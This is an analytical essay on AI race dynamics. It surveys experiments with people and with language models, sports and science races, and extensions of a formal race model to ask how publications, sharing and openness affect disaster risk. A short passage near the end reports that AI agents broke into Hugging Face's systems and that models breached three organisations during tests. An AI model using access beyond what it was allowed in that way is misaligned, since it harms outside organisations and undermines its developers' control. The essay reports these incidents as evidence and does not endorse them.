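Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and asked each to run a company racing against another. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe, and Unsafe moved a player half a step further than Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players also earned a few points in each round, and an Unsafe choice always earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one.

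The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each player could see the other's progress, accumulated risk and previous choice.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict that player's choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

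They then added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One of the paper's figure captions reverses this difference.) It is hard to know how much of the increase came from the lower risk, because the mix of participants also changed. South Africans made up 69 percent of the new participants, compared with 23 percent in the version with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent in the version with a maximum of 90 percent. The differences between the versions are not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

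The players were also much less sensitive to risk than evolutionary theory would suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies to the earlier model. Both copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, a later paper by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, the extended model in its main setting predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time as the maximum risk rises.

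Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much less reliable to fit the real choices better. In the fitted version, a player that compares its strategy with one earning 50 points more switches to it only 62 percent of the time, compared with practically always in the main setting.

### How players responded to the gap

After their registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They say these analyses were exploratory, so some of the patterns could be due to chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

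The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.607 (p = 0.002). If a player who has just chosen Safe has a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when the rival also chose Safe, the coefficient implies a chance of about 65 percent when the rival chose Unsafe.

The effect of position is less clear. If both players chose Safe in the last round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe (the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296, p = 0.048). But if the player's own last choice was Unsafe, a second coefficient of 0.466 (p = 0.011) is added, which more than cancels the first. The table shows the sum of the relevant coefficients for each possible pair of choices. The odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

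| Choices in the last round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

The paper's title therefore overstates these results. Players who had just played safe took more risk when they were behind, but players who had just taken a risk were, if anything, more likely to take another when they were ahead. A simpler regression, in which position has the same effect regardless of the last choices, links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly at the 5 percent level.

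The results also depend on the form of the regression. If it leaves out the player's first choice in the race, the coefficient for position after two Safe choices shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair of players its own baseline. This puts the same coefficient at −0.286 (p = 0.064) and reduces the coefficient for the rival's last move to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that happened to contain two risk-takers. Alternatively, an early exchange of Unsafe moves may have influenced both players' choices for the rest of the race, in which case the pair's baseline would absorb a real effect.

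In this game, a player's position is hard to separate from their past behaviour. Both players start level, and the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often. A one-step lead means the leader has made two more Unsafe choices than the follower. In the 2016 model, the leader is ahead because it is more capable. If some players like taking risks, they will tend to be in front and to keep choosing Unsafe, even if their position has no effect on them. Giving one player a head start at random would separate the effect of position from that of a taste for risk.

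The regression also cannot show whether a closer race is safer overall, because it assumes that position has a linear effect. Suppose that both players have just chosen Safe and a one-step gap closes. The regression then predicts that the leader becomes more likely to choose Unsafe and the follower less likely, by equal amounts on the scale it uses, even if one player's response was actually much stronger. Comparing the total number of Unsafe choices in close and lopsided races would be a better test.

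The biggest difference from the AI race models is that a setback affected only the winner. A player who was certain to lose therefore had a reason to be reckless, since every Unsafe choice gained it 1.4 points at no risk. A player who was certain to win gained the same 1.4 points, but in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each Unsafe choice also lost it more than ten points on average by making a setback more likely. In the 2016 model, a follower concedes because it would endanger itself along with everyone else if it won by being reckless.

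Position and recent choices also explain little of what people did. Pham and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the human players' choices from their own last move, their rival's last move, the gap, the maximum risk and the round number. Its balanced accuracy, which weights Safe and Unsafe choices equally, was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Language models in the same game

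Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues also had language models play the game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56 percent for people. Three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

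The models' choices also depended on different factors. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so the gap did not help the prediction algorithm forecast the model's next move. The gap was the most useful predictor for GPT-5-nano, but this model chose Unsafe so rarely that the algorithm failed to predict when it would.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. This fits the idea that followers gamble. But when the researchers told it that the company's executive liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time and last-place players 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suggest that the copies most inclined to choose Unsafe had already moved to the front, a problem that also affects the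 human results. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe about 84 percent of the time when leading and 87 percent when last.

Instructions about risk had a much larger effect than position. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe.

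It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. This model is small, so stronger ones may do better. Still, a language model's moves in this game are poor evidence of how a company run by people would respond to a rival catching up.

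### Weightlifters and racing drivers

Weightlifting gives a clearer measure of intended risk, because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight earns a higher score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. An athlete's rank typically changes by several places over the six stages of a competition, so they could compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks within a competition.

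Athletes took the least risk when they were in first place. As their rank fell from first to sixth, the weight they announced rose by a total of 1.8 kilograms, half the usual increase from one stage to the next. Below sixth place, the announced weight fell, and athletes ranked lower than 17th took about as much risk as those in first. Genakos and Pagliero explain this fall by noting that catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking.

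These results test how followers respond, and they broadly agree with Stafford and colleagues' picture of runners who cheat when they are slightly behind but give up when they are far behind. They also suggest that a contestant who moves up from sixth place to second becomes more cautious. But rank doesn't measure the size of a lead. An athlete one kilogram ahead and an athlete ten kilograms ahead are both in first place, so these results can't show whether leaders take more risk when their lead shrinks.

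Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders performed worse under pressure. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first place. Failures were also more common when competition was more intense. Similarly, a leading AI developer with a close rival might make more mistakes even while trying to be just as careful as before. AI race models leave out this danger, because in these models a developer's risk depends only on the precautions it chooses.

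The best evidence about contestants defending their position comes from American stock-car racing. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) analysed results from NASCAR's Winston Cup Series from 1990 to 2003. They found that drivers crashed more often when more lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them in the rankings. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect. The effect of rivals below was strongest when the rankings changed little from race to race.

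This finding supports the claim that a leader takes more risk when a follower gets closer, but the study covers drivers throughout the rankings, not only those in first place. It also measures crashes, which are a less direct sign of risk-taking than a weightlifter's announcement, because a driver may crash after a mistake under pressure or because of another driver. The measure of crowding also depends on how many rivals are nearby, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one follower closing the gap.

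Followers don't always take more risk, however. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines professional teams in a contest where one side starts with an advantage. It found no support for the prediction that trailing teams take more risk in the final stage, or for the idea that leaders try harder or sabotage their rivals. Weightlifters' behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to organisations, in which many people have to agree on a change of strategy.

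### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, face a trade-off closer to the one in AI development. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A team that spends longer can produce a more accurate structure but is more likely to lose the race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this trade-off using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

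Hill and Stein's model predicts that the most promising projects will attract the most competitors, and that scientists will therefore rush them. The data fit this prediction, since structures with greater scientific potential had more teams working on them, were completed faster and were of lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing these poor structures up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

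Important projects might also produce worse structures because they are harder. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a project's potential and poor quality was weaker for this group, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. The comparison also resembles lowering enmity, since these scientists had less to lose if a rival won.

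This is good evidence that competition can lead skilled professionals to cut corners, but it doesn't show how a leader or a follower responds to the gap between them. A project with more potential offers a larger prize and attracts more competitors, and either could make scientists hurry even if the leading teams were no closer together.

### AI developers in games and in practice

Role-playing games offer looser evidence about AI developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI at the same time. When one side was about to win, the losing side often used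 military force to stop it from deploying its system. Most AI race models leave out this response.

These observations come from the game's three lead facilitators, who recalled what they had seen over almost four years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore describe what happens when people compete in the game, but they did not measure how players' caution changed with the size of a lead. The players also knew that no real disaster could follow.

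Some of what developers did in 2026 fits the models, and some does not. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the reasoning of the leader in the 2016 model. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that summer, although neither was clearly ahead. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped one type of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By late September, OpenAI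 had also paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

These cases can't show how a narrower lead affects risk-taking, because the pauses followed serious security failures. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. Nobody can observe what either company would have done after the same failures if it had been further ahead. Each may also have paused because it expected the other to slow down or hoped to avoid stricter regulation. Anthropic's policy describes only what it would do in future. Outsiders usually learn about a pause only if the company announces it, so a developer that quietly carried on under pressure from a close rival might never appear in the evidence.

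## What a publication that helps the follower does in these models

Experiments and real contests don't show how an AI developer would respond to a rival catching up, so any estimate of how a publication affects risk has to come from a model. The simplest approach is to treat the publication as a gain in capability for each developer that learns something from it, and work out the new equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues did not do this for their 2016 model, but the calculations below do, using their rules for how safe each developer chooses to be.

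### When capabilities are public

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4. The leader's safety level is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A new paper raises the follower's capability by 0.1 and leaves the leader's capability unchanged. The lead shrinks to 0.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.375, and the risk rises to 62.5 percent. The follower's weight, meaning the change in risk per unit of the follower's capability, is 0.125/0.1 = 1.25.

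As long as the lead stays between 0 and e, each unit of capability given to the follower raises the risk by 1/e, and each unit given to the leader lowers it by the same amount. If a paper gives the follower a gain of g_F and the leader a gain of g_L, then

change in risk = (g_F − g_L)/e.

Equal gains therefore leave the risk unchanged, even though both developers end up more capable. If the follower gains 0.1 and the leader gains 0.04, the risk rises by 7.5 percentage points.

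The table shows what happens to three developers whose capabilities start at 1, 0.6 and 0.45.

| Who gains | Gain | New lead | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.4 | 50% |
| Follower | 0.1 | 0.3 | 62.5% |
| Leader and follower | 0.1 each | 0.4 | 50% |
| Third developer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Third developer | 0.25 | 0.3 | 62.5% |
| Follower | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Follower | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Follower | 1 | 0.6 | 25% |

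The third developer's weight is zero until it passes the follower. After that, it is the follower, and further gains narrow the lead.

If the follower gains enough to overtake the leader and pull away, the race becomes safer again. In the example, it has to gain more than 0.8 before the risk falls below the original 50 percent. One paper would rarely provide that much, since 0.8 is four-fifths of the performance a developer gives up by taking full precautions. A long series of papers might, but the developers would be level at some point along the way, and the race could end then.

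These figures assume that the developers settle at the top of the range of equilibria, where the leader's safety level is Δ/e. At the bottom of the range, that level is Δ, and the follower's weight is 1 rather than 1.25. A gain of 0.1 would then add 10 percentage points to the risk instead of 12.5.

A publication that helps the follower can raise the risk more when enmity is lower. At an enmity of 0.4, a leader with a lead of 0.4 takes full precautions. If the publication cuts that lead from 0.4 to 0.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.75 and the risk rises from zero to 25 percent, twice the increase at an enmity of 0.8. The risk is still much lower than it was at an enmity of 0.8 before the publication.

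### When the leader already has the result

In this model, the most dangerous finding to publish is one the leader already knows, like the university team's training method in the opening example, because only the follower gains from it. A finding that is new to everyone may be harmless, because the leader and the follower gain equally and the gap between them stays the same. This assumes that a new method is worth the same to every developer that lacks it. A leader with more computing power might gain more from the new finding than the follower does, and publishing it would then widen the lead.

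The team probably doesn't know who has the method. Let p_L be the probability that the leader already has it and p_F the probability that the follower does. If the method is worth g to any developer that lacks it, the follower's expected gain is g(1 − p_F) and the leader's is g(1 − p_L). The expected change in risk is therefore

g(p_L − p_F)/e.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the leader has the method and a 20 percent chance that the follower does. If the method is worth 0.1 and enmity is 0.8, publishing it adds 6.25 percentage points to the expected risk. If the follower is more likely than the leader to have the method, perhaps because it specialises in that kind of training, publishing it lowers the expected risk.

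The follower might also find the method independently before the race ends. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar point about the misuse of AI models that anyone can download. Releasing a model adds nothing to the capability of people who would have obtained a substitute anyway. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders with fewer resources take about 1.43 years. One year after a model's release, attackers' expected capability is higher than it would have been without the release by 39 percent of what the model offers them, and defenders' by 50 percent.

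The same reasoning applies to a race between developers. Suppose the follower would take a year on average to discover the method, with the same chance of success each month. If the race ends in two years, the follower has an 86 percent chance of discovering the method by then without publication. Publishing it now therefore adds less than 2 percentage points to the expected risk, compared with 12.5 if the follower would never have found it. If the race ends in three months, publication adds almost 10 points. These figures leave out anything the follower builds on the method because it has it sooner, so they probably understate the effect of early publication.

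### When capabilities are hidden

Under private information, each developer bases its precautions on its own capability. With two developers and an enmity of 0.8, a developer's safety level is its capability divided by 1.8. If the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.5, the lead is again 0.4 and the risk is again 50 percent.

Suppose the follower gains 0.1 and the leader's beliefs don't change. The leader still wins with a safety level of 0.5, so the risk stays at 50 percent. If the follower gains 0.5 instead, it wins with a capability of 1 and a safety level of about 0.56, and the risk falls to 44 percent. The most capable developer always wins this race, and more capable developers take more precautions. A gain that the follower's rivals don't know about therefore either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged.

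However, the leader can read a published paper too, and will suspect that its rivals are using it. Suppose everyone knows that the lowest possible capability has risen from 0 to k, and that capabilities are now equally likely to be anywhere between k and µ. A developer with capability x is now more capable than a given rival with probability (x − k)/(µ − k), instead of x/µ. Setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to its cost, as before, gives

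es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x − k,

where s′ is again the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

s = (x − k)/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If k is 0.1 and the leader's capability stays at 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and the risk rises to about 56 percent. This increase is less than half the increase under public information. If the leader also gains 0.1, x − k and the risk don't change.

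The effect depends on what the developers believe. A leader that thinks a paper has helped the follower becomes less careful, even if the follower already had the method or cannot use it. A paper that only the follower notices would do no harm, but a famous one could raise the risk without teaching anyone anything if every developer thought it had helped the others.

In the no-information case, raising the lowest possible capability from 0 to k narrows the capability range, and each developer's safety level falls from µ/(en) to (µ − k)/(en). With two developers (n = 2), an enmity of e = 0.8 and an initial range of µ = 1, raising the lowest possible capability to 0.1 increases the risk from 37.5 percent to about 44 percent.

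A developer's own papers can also reveal how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this can raise or lower risk, depending on how close the rivals turn out to be. The university team's paper would reveal much less about developers' capabilities, because the team isn't in the race.

### Sharing discoveries to reduce enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries to reduce enmity. They don't estimate how much a shared discovery would reduce it, but their model implies how large the reduction must be to keep the risk from rising. If sharing a discovery narrows the leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.3, enmity must fall from 0.8 to 0.6 to keep the leader's safety level at 0.5. If enmity falls only to 0.7, the risk rises from 50 to 57 percent.

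To offset a narrower lead, enmity has to fall by the same proportion as the lead, a quarter in this example. A leader that gave away the same 0.1 from a lead of only 0.2 would need to halve enmity. Sharing to build trust is therefore more likely to work when the lead is wide.

Even a fall in e from 0.8 to 0.6 would be a large effect for one discovery. A developer's payoff from a rival's safe victory is 1 − e, so the follower would have to value the leader's safe victory twice as much, at 0.4 instead of 0.2. A promise to share the profits from the finished AI might achieve that more easily than a research paper.

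The model uses one level of enmity for everyone, but only the follower's enmity affects the leader's safety in this equilibrium. The leader has to stop the follower from overtaking, and the follower's decision depends on how much it would mind losing. A shared discovery therefore reduces the relevant enmity only if it improves the follower's opinion of the leader. A leader that gives its rival a useful method may earn some goodwill. If a university publishes the method, the lead still narrows, but enmity probably stays the same because the follower has no reason to thank the leader.

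### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader could also ask for something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) examines a deal in which the follower stops pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

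In their model, two states add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Research costs money and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. One future discovery will be transformative AI, which gives the winner a lasting advantage and leaves the loser worse off. Nobody knows how many discoveries away it is. Until then, each state profits from what it knows, and profits more from knowledge its rival lacks.

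Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The follower gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the follower is one discovery behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

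The payoffs in the example explain why the leader hesitates. Each discovery that only the leader has is worth 0.9 to it per period, and sharing the discovery cuts that to 0.45. In return, the leader avoids an expected loss of 0.25 per period from the follower's failures and removes the danger of losing the race, which would leave it 5 points per period worse off than winning.

If that difference is only 2 points, a deal isn't possible at any gap. The follower would accept one at any distance, but losing the race is no longer bad enough for the leader to give something up for protection against it. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation possible here, although in many race models they make developers less careful.

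The gap doesn't always need an upper limit. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will accept a deal or give up, but if they are worth too much, both states race regardless of the gap.

If the leader shares technology in exchange for the follower staying out of the race, the gap stays constant, so the follower can return to the race if the leader cheats. If the leader pays money instead, the gap keeps growing, and once the follower is too far behind to threaten the leader, the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this might refuse the deal at the start. In some other cases, money works and technology doesn't.

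Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only barred other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

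The treaty's success is weaker evidence for the deal than it appears from these numbers, because alliances with nuclear powers also gave many countries a reason not to build weapons. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue a bomb, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. A follower in an AI race might likewise use shared technology to get closer to building what it had promised to avoid.

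An AI agreement could also be harder to police. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that AI is intangible and so would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more of it becomes open source. It concluded that the IAEA's verification methods would not work for AI.

Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive without verification. If the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, the follower may still keep its promise when transformative AI is far off or failures are costly. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on a fixed schedule instead. This arrangement is fragile, because a leader that has made no new discoveries may have nothing to hand over, and the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating. In both cases only one side is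 unable to monitor the other, so these findings don't show that a deal would hold if neither side could monitor the other.

Unlike this kind of deal, open publication gives a method to everyone, whether or not they show restraint, and nobody can take it back if the follower starts racing. Publication also changes the gap, which the deal is designed to keep constant. In the Goldilocks example, a paper that moved the follower from three discoveries behind to two could make a deal possible, but another that moved it to one behind would ruin that deal.

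Developers in this model don't choose how careful to be, so the model can't directly show whether the leader would become safer. In the 2016 model, a leader whose only rival withdrew could take full precautions. If a third developer were still racing, the leader's safety would depend on its lead over that developer, and the leader might need to make a second deal.

### Bostrom's arguments about openness

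*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) contains the most detailed discussion of open publication in an AI race. Bostrom, who also worked on the 2016 model, mainly considers developers that promptly release their code and publish their ideas. He expects this to benefit society in the short and medium term because more people can use existing technology. He worries mainly about the last stage before AI surpasses human abilities.

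If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader might then be unable to pause for safety work. If its AI needed six months of extra safety work after everything else was finished, a less careful rival could win the race in that time. The leader might also be unable to use a safety measure that slowed its AI down. And with more developers near the front, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

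In one of his notes, Bostrom uses a small model, which he calls too simple to be realistic, to show how publishing ideas helps small groups. In the model, building an AI takes three key ideas. A lone researcher has a 9.5 percent chance of finding each idea in time, and a group of ten has a 63 percent chance. The group is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher if all three ideas are secret, but less than seven times as likely if two are public.

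Bostrom also gives reasons why openness could make AI safer. Outside researchers can examine a system only if they know enough about it. They may help more with safety than with performance, because a developer gets frequent feedback on how well its AI works but can more easily fool itself about the danger. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than the developer does. If a developer is unusually careful, however, less careful outsiders could draw its attention away from safety. Bostrom warns that most groups probably think they are unusually careful.

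Openness could also reduce enmity. Developers that expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. But this requires a commitment that lasts until the end of the race, when openness is most dangerous. Bostrom notes that a developer could publish early, when its ideas would probably spread anyway, and become secretive later. Its rivals would therefore have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the final benefits.

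He therefore distinguishes between kinds of openness. Openness about a developer's goals and how it is run should build trust, while openness about its capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He thinks sharing safety techniques seems unambiguously good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

The 2016 model gives one reason to doubt even this. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the lead is 0.4, and a new technique lets developers take the same precautions with three-quarters of the usual loss in performance. The technique doesn't change anyone's capability. If nobody had it before, publishing it raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the risk from 50 to 33 percent.

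If the leader already uses the technique in secret, publication raises the risk instead. To overtake a leader with a safety level of s, a follower without the technique has to reduce its own safety level to 0.75s − 0.4. It prefers to concede if that level is no more than 0.2s, so the leader can set s at about 0.73, and the risk is 27 percent. Once the follower has the technique, it can overtake at a higher safety level than before. The leader then has to lower its own safety level to 0.67, and the risk rises to 33 percent. If the paper also raised the follower's capability by 0.1, as the university team's method might, the risk would reach 50 percent.

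This calculation depends on the leader always winning. If the follower sometimes won, or ran dangerous tests before losing, the technique would reduce the risk from the follower's work, and that benefit could easily outweigh the added risk from the leader's response.

Openness also affects who controls AI. Bostrom thinks it makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits for itself, but also makes it harder for the world to coordinate against later dangers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom's analysis, calls the fear of concentrated power justified and notes that AI safety researchers disagree about how open the field should be. A reader who fears a dictatorship more than an accident might reasonably accept a closer race, but race models that count only disasters leave this choice out.

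jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, argues that open models probably don't add to the race and may even weaken it. They could, for example, lower the price developers can charge for closed models. If customers can get a free model worth $8 a day to them, they will pay at most $2 a day for a closed model worth $10, and some developers may decide that training a new model isn't worth the cost. Those that continue still earn as much as before from each further improvement, so a free model might reduce the number of competitors without slowing the ones that remain.

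Gan makes the strongest case for openness. In Gan's ideal race, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately and they all slow down. Immediate publication removes any chance of getting ahead, and it makes each laboratory bear the full danger of its own research, because its discoveries also move the others forward. If they published six months late, a laboratory could stay up to six months ahead, and by Gan's formula a six-month lead would multiply its odds of winning against a rival by almost 1.6. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals that could use the findings without publishing their own.

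In the 2016 model, by contrast, disaster would be certain if everyone published immediately and this left all the developers equally capable. The two models differ because Gan's laboratories cannot get ahead once they share everything, whereas developers in the 2016 model can still win by being less careful.

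## How large the effect is and how it depends on who is helped

In the 2016 model, a publication that gives the follower 0.1 units of capability can add 12.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. This is hard to apply to a real paper, because a researcher can guess how much time a result would save but not how many units of capability it would add. But a developer in the model gains one unit by dropping all its precautions, which implies that one unit corresponds to the time full precautions take.

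### From months to units

Suppose the leader is two months ahead. If full precautions would delay a developer by six months, the lead is 2/6, or about 0.33 units. If they would delay it by one month, the lead is 2 units.

A new paper then saves the follower one week, or about 0.23 months. If full precautions take six months, that week equals 0.038 units. Dividing by the enmity of 0.8 gives a 4.8 percentage point increase in risk, from 58.3 to 63.1 percent. If full precautions take one month, the leader still has time for all of them after losing a week of its lead, so the risk stays at zero.

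A leader can justify full precautions as long as its lead is at least the enmity, e, times the delay they cause. With a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.8, that allows a delay of up to 2.5 months. The table shows the effect of the same week for other delays.

| Delay from full precautions | Lead in units | Risk before the paper | Added by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 0% | 0 points |
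| 2.5 months | 0.8 | 0% | 11.5 points |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 17% | 9.6 points |
| 6 months | 0.33 | 58% | 4.8 points |
| 12 months | 0.17 | 79% | 2.4 points |

The paper does the most harm when the lead is just long enough for the leader to be fully safe. If precautions take much longer than that, the leader has already given up most of them and has fewer left to drop.

Even 2.4 points is a very large effect for one paper, partly because the model assumes that the highest score always wins, so every day of the lead matters. If luck also matters, the risk curve is flat near a tie, and changing the lead by a week may have very little effect on risk. A paper may also save less time than it seems to, because a method that shortens one task by a week brings the finished AI forward by a week only if the rest of the project was waiting for that task.

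### If carelessness does not guarantee a disaster

The 2016 model also assumes that a winner who takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. A more general version replaces that certainty with a probability h. A winner with safety level s then causes a disaster with probability h(1 − s), and the original model is the case where h = 1. The derivation below uses the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues, but the result is not in their paper.

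To overtake, the follower has to reduce its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about 1 − h(1 − s + Δ). If it concedes, it expects (1 − e)(1 − h(1 − s)). It therefore prefers to concede if

s ≤ Δ/e − (1 − h)/h.

The last term is zero when h = 1 and grows as h falls, because a follower that risks less by overtaking is harder to deter. But the follower can't reduce its safety below zero, so it can never overtake a leader whose safety level is Δ or less. The leader's safety is therefore the larger of

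Δ and Δ/e − (1 − h)/h, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose h is 0.2 and enmity is still 0.8. If full precautions take six months, the two-month lead gives the leader a safety level of 0.33, and the risk of disaster is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 13 percent. The paper that saves the follower a week now adds about 0.8 percentage points to that risk instead of 4.8. If full precautions take one month, the paper still adds nothing.

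Most of this reduction comes directly from the smaller h, since each precaution the leader gives up now does a fifth as much damage. The rest arises because the risk of disaster no longer restrains the follower. If h is smaller than e, the follower would give up all precautions if it needed to do so to win. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ, the highest that keeps it out of the follower's reach. This is the only equilibrium in which developers don't randomise, so the earlier uncertainty about where in the range they would settle disappears.

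A less dangerous technology (a lower h) can make the race more dangerous. With a lead of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader takes full precautions if h is 1, so there is no risk. If h is 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.8 and the risk rises to 16 percent. If h is 0.2, the risk is 4 percent, still higher than when h is 1. This is risk compensation again, this time by the follower, which is more willing to take risks when the technology is less dangerous.

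There is no agreed value for h. Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent for a state that races, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Of the more than 2,700 researchers in the largest group they cite, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. These answers are a doubtful guide to h because the researchers were judging how AI would turn out overall, presumably with some precautions in place, whereas h is the risk from a developer that takes none.

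### How far apart developers are

A two-month lead is plausible among the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between OpenAI's model and Google's corresponds to a little over two months. This estimate is rough because the uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide.

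The top position also changes hands often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 held it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical model has kept it for about seven weeks. These figures are for models, not companies, so a company that replaces its own best model seems to count as a change of leader. They also don't show how far ahead the leader was, because a model can hold first place for weeks by a very small margin.

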